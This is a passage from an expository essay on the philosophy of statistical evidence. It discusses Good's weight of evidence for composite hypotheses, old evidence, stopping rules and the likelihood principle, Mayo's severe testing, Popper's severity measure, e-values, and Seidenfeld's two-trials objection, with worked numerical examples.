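Once the range easily covers the measurement, making it ten times wider divides the average likelihood by ten, which lowers the weight of evidence that the watch is inaccurate by 10 db. Widening the range further lowers it without limit, so someone who tries to be neutral by allowing any rate, however large, will conclude that the watch is accurate whatever the measurement shows.

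The same wide ranges do no harm if we only want to estimate the rate. All three give an estimate of about 2.5 seconds a day, with an uncertainty of about 1 second. In an example from Titelbaum, two people start with different opinions about the balls in an urn and move closer together as they watch the same draws. More measurements of the watch would make estimates of its rate converge in the same way. The extra measurements would not remove the 10 db difference between two ranges, although that difference might become a small part of the total weight.

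### Living with the prior weights

Good accepted that the general measure is Bayesian. When Rubin objected that P(E|H) is not well defined for a composite hypothesis, Good agreed for non-Bayesian statistics but replied that a "sharp" Bayesian assumes it has a definite value. He described the ratio of two simple likelihoods as "a very special case". So when Good claimed that the weight of evidence does not depend on the initial probability of H, he meant the probability of H as a whole. The weight can still depend on how initial probability is spread among the simple hypotheses that make up H or its rival.

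Likelihoodists prefer to restrict the measure to simple hypotheses. According to Monney's *From Likelihood to Plausibility* (2013), Richard Royall holds that the law of likelihood generally does not apply to composite hypotheses. Monney illustrates the drawback with a treatment from the early 1980s in which a machine supplied oxygen to the blood of critically ill newborn babies. About 20% survived with the older treatment, and researchers thought the new one might save at least 80%. Royall compares a survival rate of exactly 80% with one of exactly 20%, but the researchers' hypothesis was "at least 80%", which is composite.

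In a case like this, the weighted-average theorem can make the restriction unnecessary. Suppose the first five babies survive. The factor for a rate of 80% over a rate of 20% is 4⁵, or 1,024, and the factor for 100% over 20% is 5⁵, or 3,125. However we weight the rates from 80% to 100%, the weight of evidence for "at least 80%" over 20% is between 30.1 and 34.9 db. A likelihoodist can accept this conclusion without choosing a prior.

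Monney proposes a more general weight of evidence that applies to composite hypotheses without prior weights. It requires a model of how each observation comes about, as well as the observation's probability. This replaces the problem of choosing prior weights with the problem of choosing a model, because two models can give every observation the same probability and still produce different weights. In one of Monney's examples, an urn holds four balls, each black or white. After a single white draw, the ratio for "one or two white balls" against "three white balls" is 0.83 under one model and 0.67 under another. Averaging the likelihoods with equal prior weights would give 0.50.

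Under the second model, if every draw is the same colour, the weight for several hypotheses together is the highest of their likelihoods. Some statisticians recommend comparing the highest likelihoods in every case, much as the likelihood-ratio significance test does. This needs no prior weights, but it favours flexible hypotheses, since adding members to a hypothesis can raise its maximum but never lower it. For the coin, the maximised ratio is 11.5 against fairness. Turing's theorem that the expected factor in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1 does not hold for the maximised ratio. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the maximised ratio in favour of a bias averages about 13.

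An extreme example shows the bias. Let H′ be the hypothesis that the results of the 100 tosses match some list fixed in advance, without specifying which. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and one of them must fit perfectly, so the maximised ratio against a fair coin is always 2¹⁰⁰, or 301 db. If we instead average over the lists with equal weights, the factor is exactly 1, which is correct because the tosses are no evidence either way.

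The remaining option is to report a range. Good believed that interval probabilities were more fundamental than exact ones, and used exact ones in his survey for simplicity. For the coin, no choice of weights can give more than 10.6 db against fairness. If equal biases towards heads and tails get equal weight, the maximum is about 7.6 db, because at least half the weight then goes to values that do not fit the result. There is no minimum, since someone could put nearly all the weight on values of p close to zero. The upper limits still show that 61 heads cannot be strong evidence against a fair coin.

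In another of Good's examples, a range is enough to show which hypothesis the evidence favours. An urn contains 100 balls, each black or white, and the null hypothesis is that there are 50 of each colour. Someone draws a ball 90,000 times, replacing it each time, and gets black 45,300 times. A significance test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis. But the rival that fits best, 51 black balls, predicts about 45,900 black draws, and the result is about 400 times as probable under the null hypothesis. No weighted average of the rivals can fit better than the best one, so the draws give at least 26 db in favour of equal numbers, whatever the prior weights.

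### The catch-all

The denial of a scientific theory, called the catch-all, is a composite hypothesis. We cannot list all its members, because some are theories that nobody has thought of.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a measurement has a probability of 0.5 given general relativity and 0.001 given Newton's theory. It then favours general relativity over Newton's theory by 27.0 db. Suppose also that Newton's theory accounts for 90% of the probability that general relativity is false, and unknown theories for the other 10%. W(H:E) is 27.4 db if the unknown theories make the measurement impossible, but only 7.0 db if they make it certain. A 10% share for unknown theories therefore leaves the weight uncertain by about 20 db. If their share were 0.1%, the weight would lie between 24.0 and 27.0 db, but few scientists could justify giving unknown theories so small a share.

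Sober's solution is to name a rival hypothesis, as Eddington did when he compared Einstein's theory with Newton's. In a passage that Titelbaum quotes, Sober describes likelihoodism as a "fallback position" for cases where no empirical information justifies assigning probabilities to the hypotheses.

Sober concedes that where we know all the probabilities, as with the ace of spades and the black card, the Bayesian verdict is right and the law of likelihood is wrong. Titelbaum compares trusting the law where we cannot check it to trusting a magazine on distant countries after finding it badly wrong about a local matter. He adds that if a few unknown cards were missing from the pack, nobody could calculate the initial probabilities objectively, but our judgement about the spade would not change. He concludes that likelihoods alone cannot measure evidential favouring, and that we also need initial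 probabilities or the likelihood of the catch-all.

This conclusion is right about outright confirmation, because W(H:E) requires the likelihood of the catch-all, which a comparison with one rival doesn't provide. But Einstein's and Newton's theories exclude each other, unlike the ace of spades and the black card. For exclusive hypotheses, the likelihood ratio correctly gives the change in their relative probability, so Eddington could report that change using the ratio alone.

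However, naming a rival does not always produce a simple hypothesis. Newton's theory predicts a planet's orbit only when combined with a list of the bodies that pull on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers added an unseen planet to the list and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also rotated slightly faster than the theory predicted, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. According to Costa, another unseen planet could not explain this difference because observations had almost ruled one out, while general relativity gave the right figure without any adjustable parameter.

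We again need prior weights to quantify the comparison. Suppose that unseen matter could have produced any rotation from 0 to 100 seconds of arc, all equally probable, and that the measurement has a standard error of 1 second and agrees exactly with general relativity. The weight of evidence for general relativity over this version of Newton's theory is then 16.0 db. With a range of 0 to 1,000 seconds, it would be 26.0 db.

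### Old evidence

A further difficulty is the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit since 1859, and Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained it. By then nobody doubted the observation, so its probability was 1. If P(E) is 1, then P(E|H) is also 1 for every hypothesis with a probability above zero. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 and the weight of evidence is zero, yet physicists regard Mercury's orbit as some of the best early evidence for general relativity.

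The problem remains if we are slightly less than certain of the evidence. Suppose a theory has a probability of 0.1, and E has a probability of 1 if the theory is true and 1/9 if it is false. Learning E then provides 9.5 db of evidence for the theory and raises its probability to 0.5. Now suppose someone becomes 99% sure of E and calculates both likelihoods from their new beliefs. The likelihoods are now 1 and 0.98, which gives a weight of only 0.09 db. If the likelihoods describe present beliefs, evidence loses its weight as we become surer of it. The difference measure and the probability ratio have the same problem.

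Good's notation suggests a first reply. Answering the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, Good distinguished W(H:E) from W(H:E|E), which is always zero because E is already given. To measure what the evidence from Mercury contributed, we must leave it out of the background. We must also leave it out of the initial odds, or we would count it twice.

It is not obvious what background knowledge remains when we leave out E. Colin Howson proposed using the probabilities that scientists would have had if they had not known E. But astronomers who did not know how Mercury moves would also lack many of the observations from which they worked out its motion, and perhaps some beliefs about the other planets. Different ways of removing these observations and beliefs could lead to different likelihoods.

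Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, tests such replies with examples in which the correct answer is clear. In one, Clark draws a white ball from an urn containing three balls and puts it back. He learns only afterwards that someone tossed a coin to choose between two urns, the first with two black balls and one white, and the second with one black ball and two white. He should reason that the probability of drawing white was 1/3 from the first urn and 2/3 from the second. The draw therefore favours the second urn by 3.0 db and gives it a probability of 2/3.

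These likelihoods cannot be Clark's current degrees of belief, because he already knows that the ball was white. They cannot be his earlier ones either, because he had not thought about the two urns before the draw. They might be the degrees of belief that he would or should have had earlier if he had considered the urns. Climenhaga answers this suggestion with a second case, in which a newborn called Ernest comes out of one of two such urns holding a white ball. This is the first thing Ernest learns, and he has no degrees of belief before then. When he later hears about the urns, the correct likelihoods are again 1/3 and 2/3, even though he never had beliefs without also having the evidence.

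Climenhaga concludes that the probabilities in such reasoning are degrees of support, which are relations between propositions and do not depend on what anyone believes or when they learned it. The philosopher James Hawthorne had argued in *Degree-of-belief and degree-of-support* (2005) that Bayesians need degrees of belief for making decisions and degrees of support for assessing evidence, and that support is not just a kind of counterfactual belief. On this view, the likelihood of the second urn is 2/3 because of the urn's contents under that hypothesis, and it remains 2/3 after the draw.

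Einstein already knew how Mercury moves, but in 1915 he learned that his theory explained it. Daniel Garber and others took a different approach by treating this discovery as the new evidence. It could explain why Einstein suddenly became more confident, but it does not help Clark, whose likelihoods would both still be 1 after he noticed that the second urn explains his draw better. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"*, describes Jan Sprenger's solution as combining Garber's approach with Howson's. Scientists imagine that they do not know E, and ask how much the discovery that H explains E would then support H. This gives the discovery a positive weight, but Einstein became more confident while knowing how Mercury moves, so the calculation about imagined beliefs still has to be connected to his real ones.

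For measuring evidence, the most convincing answer is that the hypotheses fix the likelihoods, because this explains why Clark's and Ernest's calculations are correct. It works best for simple hypotheses. Climenhaga allows that degrees of support may be imprecise, or that more than one set of them may be acceptable. This could well be true of the degree to which "general relativity is false" supports Mercury's observed motion. If likelihoods are degrees of support, it does not matter that astronomers knew the motion in advance, but this does not tell us what number to put in the denominator.

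## Should the sampling plan, or the way the hypothesis was chosen, count?

The weight of evidence depends only on the two likelihoods. It makes no difference when the investigator planned to stop, what other results were possible, or whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Many statisticians consider this a serious fault. Those in the tradition of Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson judge evidence by how often the method that produced it would mislead us, which can depend on the sampling plan and on how the hypothesis was chosen.

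### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times, and the last toss is a tail. A significance test of the null hypothesis that the coin is fair measures how surprising this result is by the p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here we count a result as more extreme if it suggests a stronger bias towards heads. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

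To calculate a p-value, we need to know what else could have happened. If the experimenter planned twelve tosses, results at least as extreme have nine or more heads. These make up 299 of the 4,096 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.073. If she planned to toss until the third tail, results at least as extreme take twelve or more tosses. This happens when the first eleven tosses contain at most two tails, as they do in 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. At the usual 5% threshold, the same twelve tosses are significant only under the second plan.

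The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. The table compares a fair coin with one that lands heads 75% of the time.

| Plan | Probability of the result, fair coin | Probability of the result, biased coin | Factor for the bias | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss twelve times | 0.054 | 0.258 | 4.8 | 0.073 |
| Toss until the third tail | 0.013 | 0.065 | 4.8 | 0.033 |

Three tails can fall among twelve tosses in 220 orders, but in only 55 if the last toss must be a tail. Whichever number applies, it multiplies both likelihoods and cancels in their ratio, so the weight of evidence is 6.8 db either way.

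The same thing happens with more complicated plans. The probability that an experimenter gets a particular sequence and then stops is

P(sequence|H) × s

where s is the probability that she would continue after each earlier toss and stop after the last one, given what she had seen. If her decisions depend only on the tosses, s is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels from the ratio.

The probability of stopping does not cancel out of the likelihood ratio if the reason for stopping carries information of its own. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (Mayo, 2018) repeats an example by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage, in which a man counts how often lions drink at a pool until lions chase him away. The chase is more probable if lions come often, so it is part of the evidence.

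The general claim, called the likelihood principle, is that two sets of data carry the same evidence about the hypotheses under consideration if their likelihoods are proportional across all those hypotheses. It differs from the law of likelihood, which identifies the hypothesis that the evidence favours. Bayesians usually accept the likelihood principle, because Bayes's theorem uses the data only through the likelihoods. Significance tests violate the principle, as in the coin example.

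*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells a story by the statistician John Pratt that makes the principle attractive. An engineer measures some voltages, and a statistician calculates a p-value. The statistician then learns that the voltmeter reads only up to 10. Every reading was below 10, but the meter would not have recorded a higher voltage, so the statistician must redo the calculation. The engineer explains that she had a second meter for higher voltages, so the original calculation is correct again. The next day she discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician needs a new analysis, even though the readings have not changed.

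In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two assumptions that many of its opponents find plausible. One is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that is run matters. The other is that a summary containing all the information in the data about a parameter provides the same evidence as the full data. Statisticians still dispute the proof, and Birnbaum later rejected the principle because it gave no control over the probability of seriously misleading interpretations.

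Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, defends that concern with error. On her account, data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. A test's severity depends on what it would have shown in other circumstances, so unobserved outcomes matter. Critics object that a stopping rule is only the experimenter's intention. Mayo answers that intentions can change what a test is able to detect, and that a theory of evidence should take this into account.

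### The same p-value in a larger sample

In Good's urn of 100 black and white balls, 45,300 black draws out of 90,000 favoured the null hypothesis of 50 balls of each colour by a factor of about 400, although the result was significant at the 5% level. The conflict arises because the sample is large. Good supposed that the number of black draws is two standard deviations above half whatever the sample size, which keeps the two-sided p-value at 0.0455. The table gives the weight of evidence for 50 black balls over the best-fitting alternative the urn allows, which is 51 in every row.

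| Draws | Black draws | Weight for 50 black balls over 51 (db) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,100 | −8.7 |
| 40,000 | 20,200 | 0.0 |
| 90,000 | 45,300 | +26.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | +695 |

With 90,000 draws, one standard deviation is 150 draws, so the result is two standard deviations from what the null hypothesis predicts and four from what its nearest rival predicts. The p-value reflects only the distance from the null hypothesis.

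As a partial remedy for users of p-values, Good suggested multiplying a small p-value by √(N/100), where N is the sample size. This converts it to the equivalent for a sample of 100, provided the result is still small. For 10,000 draws the result is 0.455, which would not be considered significant, and for 90,000 draws it exceeds 1.

The urn is less of a problem for Mayo, because she also asks what the test would have shown if the true value were further from the null hypothesis. If the urn held 51 black balls, 90,000 draws would almost certainly have produced more than 45,300 black ones, so by her reasoning the data indicate fewer than 51. She treats a medical example from Richard Royall in the same way. Nine of 17 patients respond to a treatment, and the p-value for a response rate of 20% or less is below 0.003. Mayo infers that the rate is above 20%, but also that it is below 80%, because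 a rate of 80% would produce more than nine responses about 99% of the time. The likelihood ratios are consistent with both inferences, since the result favours 80% over 20% by a factor of only 4, but 50% over 20% by a factor of about 89.

### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Ignoring the stopping rule is more dangerous with p-values. Suppose measurements are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the null hypothesis is that their mean is zero. After each measurement, an investigator checks whether the average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and stops as soon as it is. Mayo gives the probability that the investigator will have rejected a true null hypothesis within various numbers of measurements.

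| Measurements allowed | Probability of a "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.193 |
| 50 | 0.320 |
| 100 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 0.531 |

If there is no limit, she is certain to succeed eventually. Good joked that a follower of Fisher could cheat by inventing an excuse to stop early, "like a gambler who leaves the table when he is ahead". He thought a Bayesian could not cheat this way.

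At a meeting of statisticians in 1959, Savage similarly argued that if significance levels must be adjusted for the stopping rule, the fault lies with significance levels. Peter Armitage, an expert on medical trials, asked whether Bayesian methods had the same problem. Savage replied that when two simple hypotheses are fixed in advance, the probability that the evidence will ever favour the false one by a factor of k is at most 1/k.

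This extends the limit for a single experiment to an investigator who checks the data continually. Suppose H is true, H′ is false, and she stops as soon as the factor for H′ reaches k.

1. Any sequence of observations at which she stops is at least k times as probable given H′ as given H.
2. She stops only once, so no two of these sequences can both occur. Their total probability given H′ is therefore at most 1.
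3. Their total probability given H is at most 1/k of that, and so at most 1/k.

The result is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. Suppose we throw a fair die until the factor reaches 20 in favor of a loaded die that shows a six one time in three. Each six doubles the factor, so it is between 20 and 40 when we stop. A loaded die would certainly reach 20 eventually, so the probability that a fair die ever does is between 1/40 and 1/20.

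Mayo objects that this did not answer Armitage, whose example had no fixed rival. Suppose that the investigator reaches 1.96 standard errors at the 169th measurement, when the average is 0.151. The evidence depends on the alternative to a mean of zero:

- If the rival is the best-fitting mean, 0.151, the data favour it by a factor of 6.8.
- If the rival is a mean of 0.5, fixed in advance, the data favour zero by a factor of about 4,400.
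- If the rival is an average over all possible means, with weights from a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the data favour zero by a factor of 1.9.

The factor in favor of the best-fitting rival is always at least 6.8 when the investigator stops, even though the null hypothesis is true. If she waits for three standard errors instead, which she is also certain to reach eventually, the factor is at least 90. A likelihoodist who chooses the rival only after seeing the data can therefore sample to a foregone conclusion too.

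In this case the proof fails at its second step. The sequences at which the investigator stops still exclude each other, but she calculates the probability of each from a different rival, and these probabilities can add up to more than 1. The averaged rival gives each sequence a single probability that does not depend on the data, so the limit of 1/k holds under continual checking.

Armitage had in mind a prior that treats every possible mean as equally probable. Whenever the investigator stops, this prior leads to the conclusion that the mean is probably not zero, just as the significance test does. But the proof does not cover this prior, because equal weights over an infinite range cannot add up to 1. The statistician George Barnard, who had originally persuaded Savage to ignore stopping rules, announced at the same meeting that he now accepted the likelihood principle only for rival hypotheses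 fixed in advance.

### The trick deck

The same weakness can appear in a single observation. Royall imagined shuffling an ordinary-looking deck and turning over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the deck is normal and 1 if it consists of 52 aces of diamonds. The card therefore favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, or 17.2 db. Any other card would have favoured a deck of 52 copies of that card just as strongly, so if we choose the rival hypothesis to match the card after the draw, a normal deck is certain to produce this much evidence against itself.

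Barnard pointed out that there is always a rival hypothesis under which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did". According to Mayo, Good recalled that the codebreakers called such hypotheses "kinkera". She compares fitting such a hypothesis to the data to firing at a barn and then drawing a target around the bullet holes.

She objects that the law of likelihood does not restrict such searches. A hypothesis built to fit the data is bound to fit them, so the fit does not test it. She had already concluded in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that the law fails as an account of evidence.

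Royall accepted the factor of 52 and denied that it was a problem. He distinguished what the evidence shows from what we should believe, and said we doubt the trick deck because it was so improbable to begin with. The card is strong evidence for a trick deck over a normal one, but not strong enough to overcome that initial improbability.

A calculation with prior probabilities supports this reply. Suppose that 1% of decks are trick decks, divided equally among the 52 cards. "All aces of diamonds" then has a prior probability of 1/5,200. Drawing the ace of diamonds multiplies this by 52, to 1/100, and rules out the other 51 kinds of trick deck. The probability that the deck is a trick deck of some kind is therefore still 1%. The weight of evidence for "some trick deck" against a normal deck is zero, because the average likelihood of the 52 kinds of trick deck is 1/52, the same as that of a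 normal deck.

The low prior is therefore not an arbitrary way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Anyone who would have accepted whichever trick deck matched the card must divide the initial probability of a trick deck among all of them, and this division exactly cancels the advantage of choosing the hypothesis after seeing the card. But this answer requires priors. A likelihoodist who refuses to assign them can report 52 separate comparisons, but cannot say that the draw is no evidence of trickery in general.

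Birnbaum's example shows that dividing the prior carelessly causes trouble. A parameter has some whole-number value from 0 to 100. If it is 0, the observation is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Otherwise, the observation always equals the parameter. Whatever number appears, it favours the matching value over 0 by a factor of 100. If all 101 values are equally probable at the start, the final probability of 0 is always 1/101, even when 0 is the true value. This was also its initial probability, so the low figure comes entirely from the choice of priors, although the observation may seem certain to mislead.

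Birnbaum's example rarely misleads us if we fix the rival before observing anything. When the parameter is 0, for instance, the probability of getting a factor of 100 in favor of 50 over 0 is 1 in 100. This protection weakens as we add rivals, even if we list them all in advance. With m rivals, the probability that at least one will ever beat the true hypothesis by a factor of k can be as high as m/k, or 1 if m is at least k.

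### Mayo's objections to low priors

Mayo gives three reasons why low priors are not enough. The first is that the same hypothesis can deserve different amounts of credit depending on how it arose. Suppose a trial records twenty outcomes and patients improve on only one, sleep. One researcher predicted this improvement, while another noticed it after searching the results. The hypothesis that the treatment improves sleep has the same prior in both cases, but Mayo thinks it has passed a much better test when it was predicted.

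Part of this difference shows up in the likelihoods if we describe the evidence correctly. Mayo imagines a firm called Pickrite that prepares many portfolios of shares and advertises only the most successful. Suppose that all five shares in the advertised portfolio rose. If a skilled firm's shares rise 90% of the time and an unskilled firm's 50%, the likelihood ratio for skill seems to be 1.8⁵, or about 19. But if the firm prepared 32 portfolios, we have learned only that at least one of them contained all winners. An unskilled firm achieves this 64% of the time and a skilled one almost always, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, and the weight of evidence falls from 12.8 to 2.0 db.

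This answers the charge that a likelihood ratio must ignore selective reporting. The hidden portfolios change the probability of what the firm shows us, so they belong in the calculation. We can make this correction only if we know about the selection, but the same is true of Mayo's own correction. The correction makes no difference to the sleep trial, though, if both researchers report all twenty outcomes. The data and the likelihoods are then identical, and a Bayesian will say the evidence is the same too. The successful prediction may show that the first researcher had good reasons for expecting better sleep, but those reasons belong in the prior.

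Her second, psychological reason is that explanations invented after the fact are often very convincing, so the people who invent them are unlikely to assign them low priors. She cites the doctor Ben Goldacre, who complains that medical journals publish trials in which researchers changed the outcomes they were measuring after seeing the data. He also complains that some editors defend this because they trust their own judgement.

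Her third reason is that data-dredging makes a test less able to detect errors whether or not the resulting hypothesis is believable, so assigning the hypothesis a low prior misidentifies the problem. She argues that a method of inference should expose this problem rather than rely on the investigator to do so, since the investigator is the person most likely to be biased.

The calculation with the trick decks weakens the third reason, since it depends on the number of rivals and not on anyone's feelings about them. But it worked because we could list all 52 rivals. A researcher who has searched a large set of data can seldom say which other patterns would have seemed worth reporting, so nobody knows how many hypotheses should share the prior probability. Requiring hypotheses to be registered in advance, or tested on new data, may be a more reliable way to guard against choosing them to fit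 the data. New data would also test the trick-deck hypothesis, because if we return the ace of diamonds, shuffle and draw again, a normal deck has only one chance in 52 of producing the same card.

Another objection comes from Ian Hacking, who had proposed the law of likelihood but turned against it in 1972. If an army numbers its tanks from 1 upwards and we capture number 2,176, the best-supported total is 2,176, because that total makes capturing this tank most probable. The likelihood ratio for 2,176 over 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4. Two hypotheses about a physical measurement can have the same ratio, but Hacking was not inclined to say that the support was exactly the same in both cases. Mayo concludes that a ratio has no fixed meaning until we know how often the method produces ratios of that size.

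For two fixed hypotheses, however, a factor of 1.4 means the same thing whether they concern tanks or measurements. It multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.4, and a correctly calculated factor of 1.4 occurs 1.4 times as often under one hypothesis as under the other. The tank case differs in that nobody would have singled out 2,176 as a hypothesis before the capture.

### Popper's measure of severity

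The idea of a severe test goes back to Karl Popper, who thought that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a sincere attempt to refute it. As Poletiek (2009), in *Popper's Severity of Test as an intuitive probabilistic model of hypothesis testing*, notes, Popper himself proposed a probabilistic measure of severity in 1963, as an alternative to purely logical falsification. In its simplest form, it is the ratio

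P(E|H and b) / P(E|b)

where b is our background knowledge. A test is severe if the theory predicts a result that we would otherwise consider improbable. A prediction that everyone already expected to come true scores close to 1.

In 1990 the philosopher Donald Gillies compared Popper's measure with Turing and Good's weight of evidence. Both use a ratio whose numerator is the probability of E if H is true. Good's denominator is the probability of E if H is false, while Popper's is the probability of E before we know whether H is true. By Bayes's theorem, Popper's ratio equals P(H|E)/P(H), so its logarithm is the probability-ratio measure.

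The two measures are close when the hypothesis is initially improbable, because the overall probability of E is then almost the same as its probability if H is false. For the malaria test, Good's factor is 91 at every clinic. Popper's ratio is 10 where 9% of the patients have malaria and 48 where 1% have it, and it approaches 91 as the disease becomes rarer. Popper believed that universal theories have a probability of zero, and in that limit the two measures coincide.

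Popper's formula uses only the probabilities of the result that occurred, so it is also unaffected by stopping rules and by when someone thought of the hypothesis. It therefore leaves out part of what Mayo means by severity. If someone draws a card and then hypothesizes an improbable trick deck, the formula gives a ratio of about 52. Requiring a sincere attempt at refutation would exclude this case, but that requirement is not part of the formula.

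### E-values

Turing proved that the average factor in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1. Since about 2020, statisticians have studied a large family of measures defined by this property, called e-values. An e-value for a null hypothesis is a non-negative function of the data whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the null hypothesis is composite, this bound must hold for every simple hypothesis it contains. The likelihood ratio against a simple null hypothesis is an e-value, and Polson and colleagues identify Good's weight of evidence as the logarithm of this ratio.

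Chugg and colleagues explain e-values as the winnings from a bet. A gambler who doubts the null hypothesis starts with $1 and makes bets that would be fair or unfavourable if it were true. Large winnings are evidence against it. Suppose she tests whether a coin is fair by staking half her money on heads before each toss, at even odds. A head multiplies her money by 1.5 and a tail halves it, so nine heads and three tails turn $1 into $4.81. This equals the likelihood ratio for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time against a fair coin.

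She can also stop whenever she likes. An e-process is a running total that remains an e-value under any stopping rule based on the data so far, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. A series of separately calculated e-values need not have this property, because someone could stop at the largest. But if each bet is fair given everything that has already happened, multiplying the results produces an e-process.

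The betting interpretation also explains what is wrong with the trick deck. A gambler who bets $1 on the ace of diamonds before the draw receives $52 if it appears and nothing otherwise. If she divides the dollar equally among all 52 cards, she always gets $1 back. She must place her bet before seeing the card. E-values therefore meet Mayo's demand that a hypothesis not be fitted to the data used to test it, but the gambler can still use earlier data to choose later bets.

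The guarantee is harder to keep when the null hypothesis is composite. Polson and colleagues point out that a Bayes factor then averages 1 only over the prior within the null hypothesis, not for each of its members. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, and the rival hypothesis is that it lands heads 75% of the time. A head gives a Bayes factor of 0.75/0.55, or 1.36, and a tail gives 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. The average is 0.96 if the true rate is 50%, but 1.04 if it is 60%. If the rate is 60% and we keep multiplying by these factors, the average grows with each independent toss, so the guarantee fails.

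A method called universal inference fixes this by dividing the rival's likelihood by the highest likelihood that any member of the null hypothesis gives the data. A head now counts for 0.75/0.6, or 1.25, and a tail for 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. The average is 0.88 at 50% and 0.95 at 60%, so the result is an e-value. However, each outcome now provides less evidence against the null hypothesis than before.

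E-values can even provide evidence against a hypothesis that has no serious rival. Chugg and colleagues describe a test of random number generators that tries to compress their output with zip. If 1,000 supposedly random bits can be stored in 980, the saving of 20 bits is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value, or 60 db of evidence against randomness. We can write this e-value as a likelihood ratio, but its numerator comes from the way zip encodes files, and nobody believes zip describes how the numbers arose.

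Chugg and colleagues compare these measures on 21 criteria from different schools of statistics. The table gives some of their verdicts. The likelihood ratio here compares two simple hypotheses, and the Bayes factor uses priors that the analyst chooses independently of the sampling plan.

| Criterion | P-value | Likelihood ratio | Bayes factor | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can count against one hypothesis without a rival | Yes | No | No | Yes |
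| Limits long-run error rates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | No | Yes | Yes | At best partly |
| Allows optional stopping within an experiment | No | Yes | Yes, but without error guarantees | Some do |
| Can combine results whose dependence is unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does not depend on the analyst | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

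They warn against treating the list as a scorecard, since the schools disagree about which criteria matter. A likelihoodist, for example, would not fault a measure for needing two hypotheses. Still, the table shows why e-values attract people on both sides of the dispute. For two simple hypotheses fixed in advance, Good's factor already has most of what each side wants, and e-values extend its error guarantee to cases where the plain likelihood ratio is undefined.

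The practical advantage is clearest when one study leads to another. In an example from Chugg and colleagues, a trial with 50 patients gives a promising but inconclusive p-value of 0.1, so the researchers' boss pays for another 30 patients. The researchers cannot pool the data and calculate an ordinary p-value, or use the standard methods for combining two p-values, because they would not have continued after every possible first result. They can instead multiply the e-value from the first group by the e-value from the second.

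E-values lack some of the properties that Good valued. A small e-value is not necessarily evidence for the null hypothesis, since a gambler who never bets always finishes with $1, and one who bets badly may lose everything even when the null hypothesis is false. Two analysts who bet differently can also get different e-values from the same data and the same null hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues reply that p-values and Bayes factors leave similar choices open, but concede that there is less agreement about what makes an e-value good than about what makes a significance test good.

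An error guarantee also does not ensure that a measure will detect a false hypothesis. Polson and colleagues show that if the rival is true, the number of observations needed for the likelihood ratio to reach a threshold is roughly the logarithm of that threshold divided by the expected weight of evidence per observation. For the loaded die, each throw provides 0.36 db on average and a factor of 20 is 13 db, so reaching it takes about 36 throws, plus a few because the six that crosses the threshold usually overshoots it. A poorly chosen e-process has the same protection against false alarms but may never reach the threshold.

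Even with a well-chosen e-value, a test usually needs more data than it would with a p-value. The reciprocal of an e-value is always a valid p-value, so the factor of 4.8 from the twelve coin tosses corresponds to a p-value of 0.21. Calculations that use the sampling plan give 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan, but 0.21 is valid whichever plan the experimenter had in mind.

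## Does the measure tell us what to believe or when to stop inquiring?

In the discussion of Good's 1985 survey, Teddy Seidenfeld accepted that weight of evidence was an exact and simple concept, but asked what he was supposed to do with it. He thought it told us neither when new evidence justifies a belief nor when we have enough evidence to stop looking for more.

### Seidenfeld's two trials

Seidenfeld's example has two trials, each of which succeeds or fails. The probability is 0.05 that neither succeeds, 0.9 that exactly one does, and 0.05 that both do. Drawing from 20 envelopes of two cards each would give the same probabilities if 18 envelopes held a red card and a black one, one held two red cards, and one held two black cards. Someone picks an envelope at random and turns over its cards in random order, and each red card counts as a success.

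Suppose that the first trial succeeds. The table shows how this affects two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Initial odds | Bayes factor | Final odds | Weight of evidence (db) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials succeed | 1/19 | 19/9 | 1/9 | +3.2 |
| The second trial succeeds | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 | −9.5 |

A red first card rules out the envelope with two black cards, so the envelope with two red cards becomes more probable. But the card probably came from a mixed envelope, in which case the second card is black.

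Once we know that the first trial succeeded, the two hypotheses are equivalent, because each is true if and only if the second trial succeeds, so anyone who believes one should believe the other. Seidenfeld considered the natural rule that we may come to believe a proposition when the weight of the new evidence in its favour is great enough. If the weight measured our reason for adopting a belief, the first success would be a reason both for and against the same belief. He added that such cases are easy to construct.

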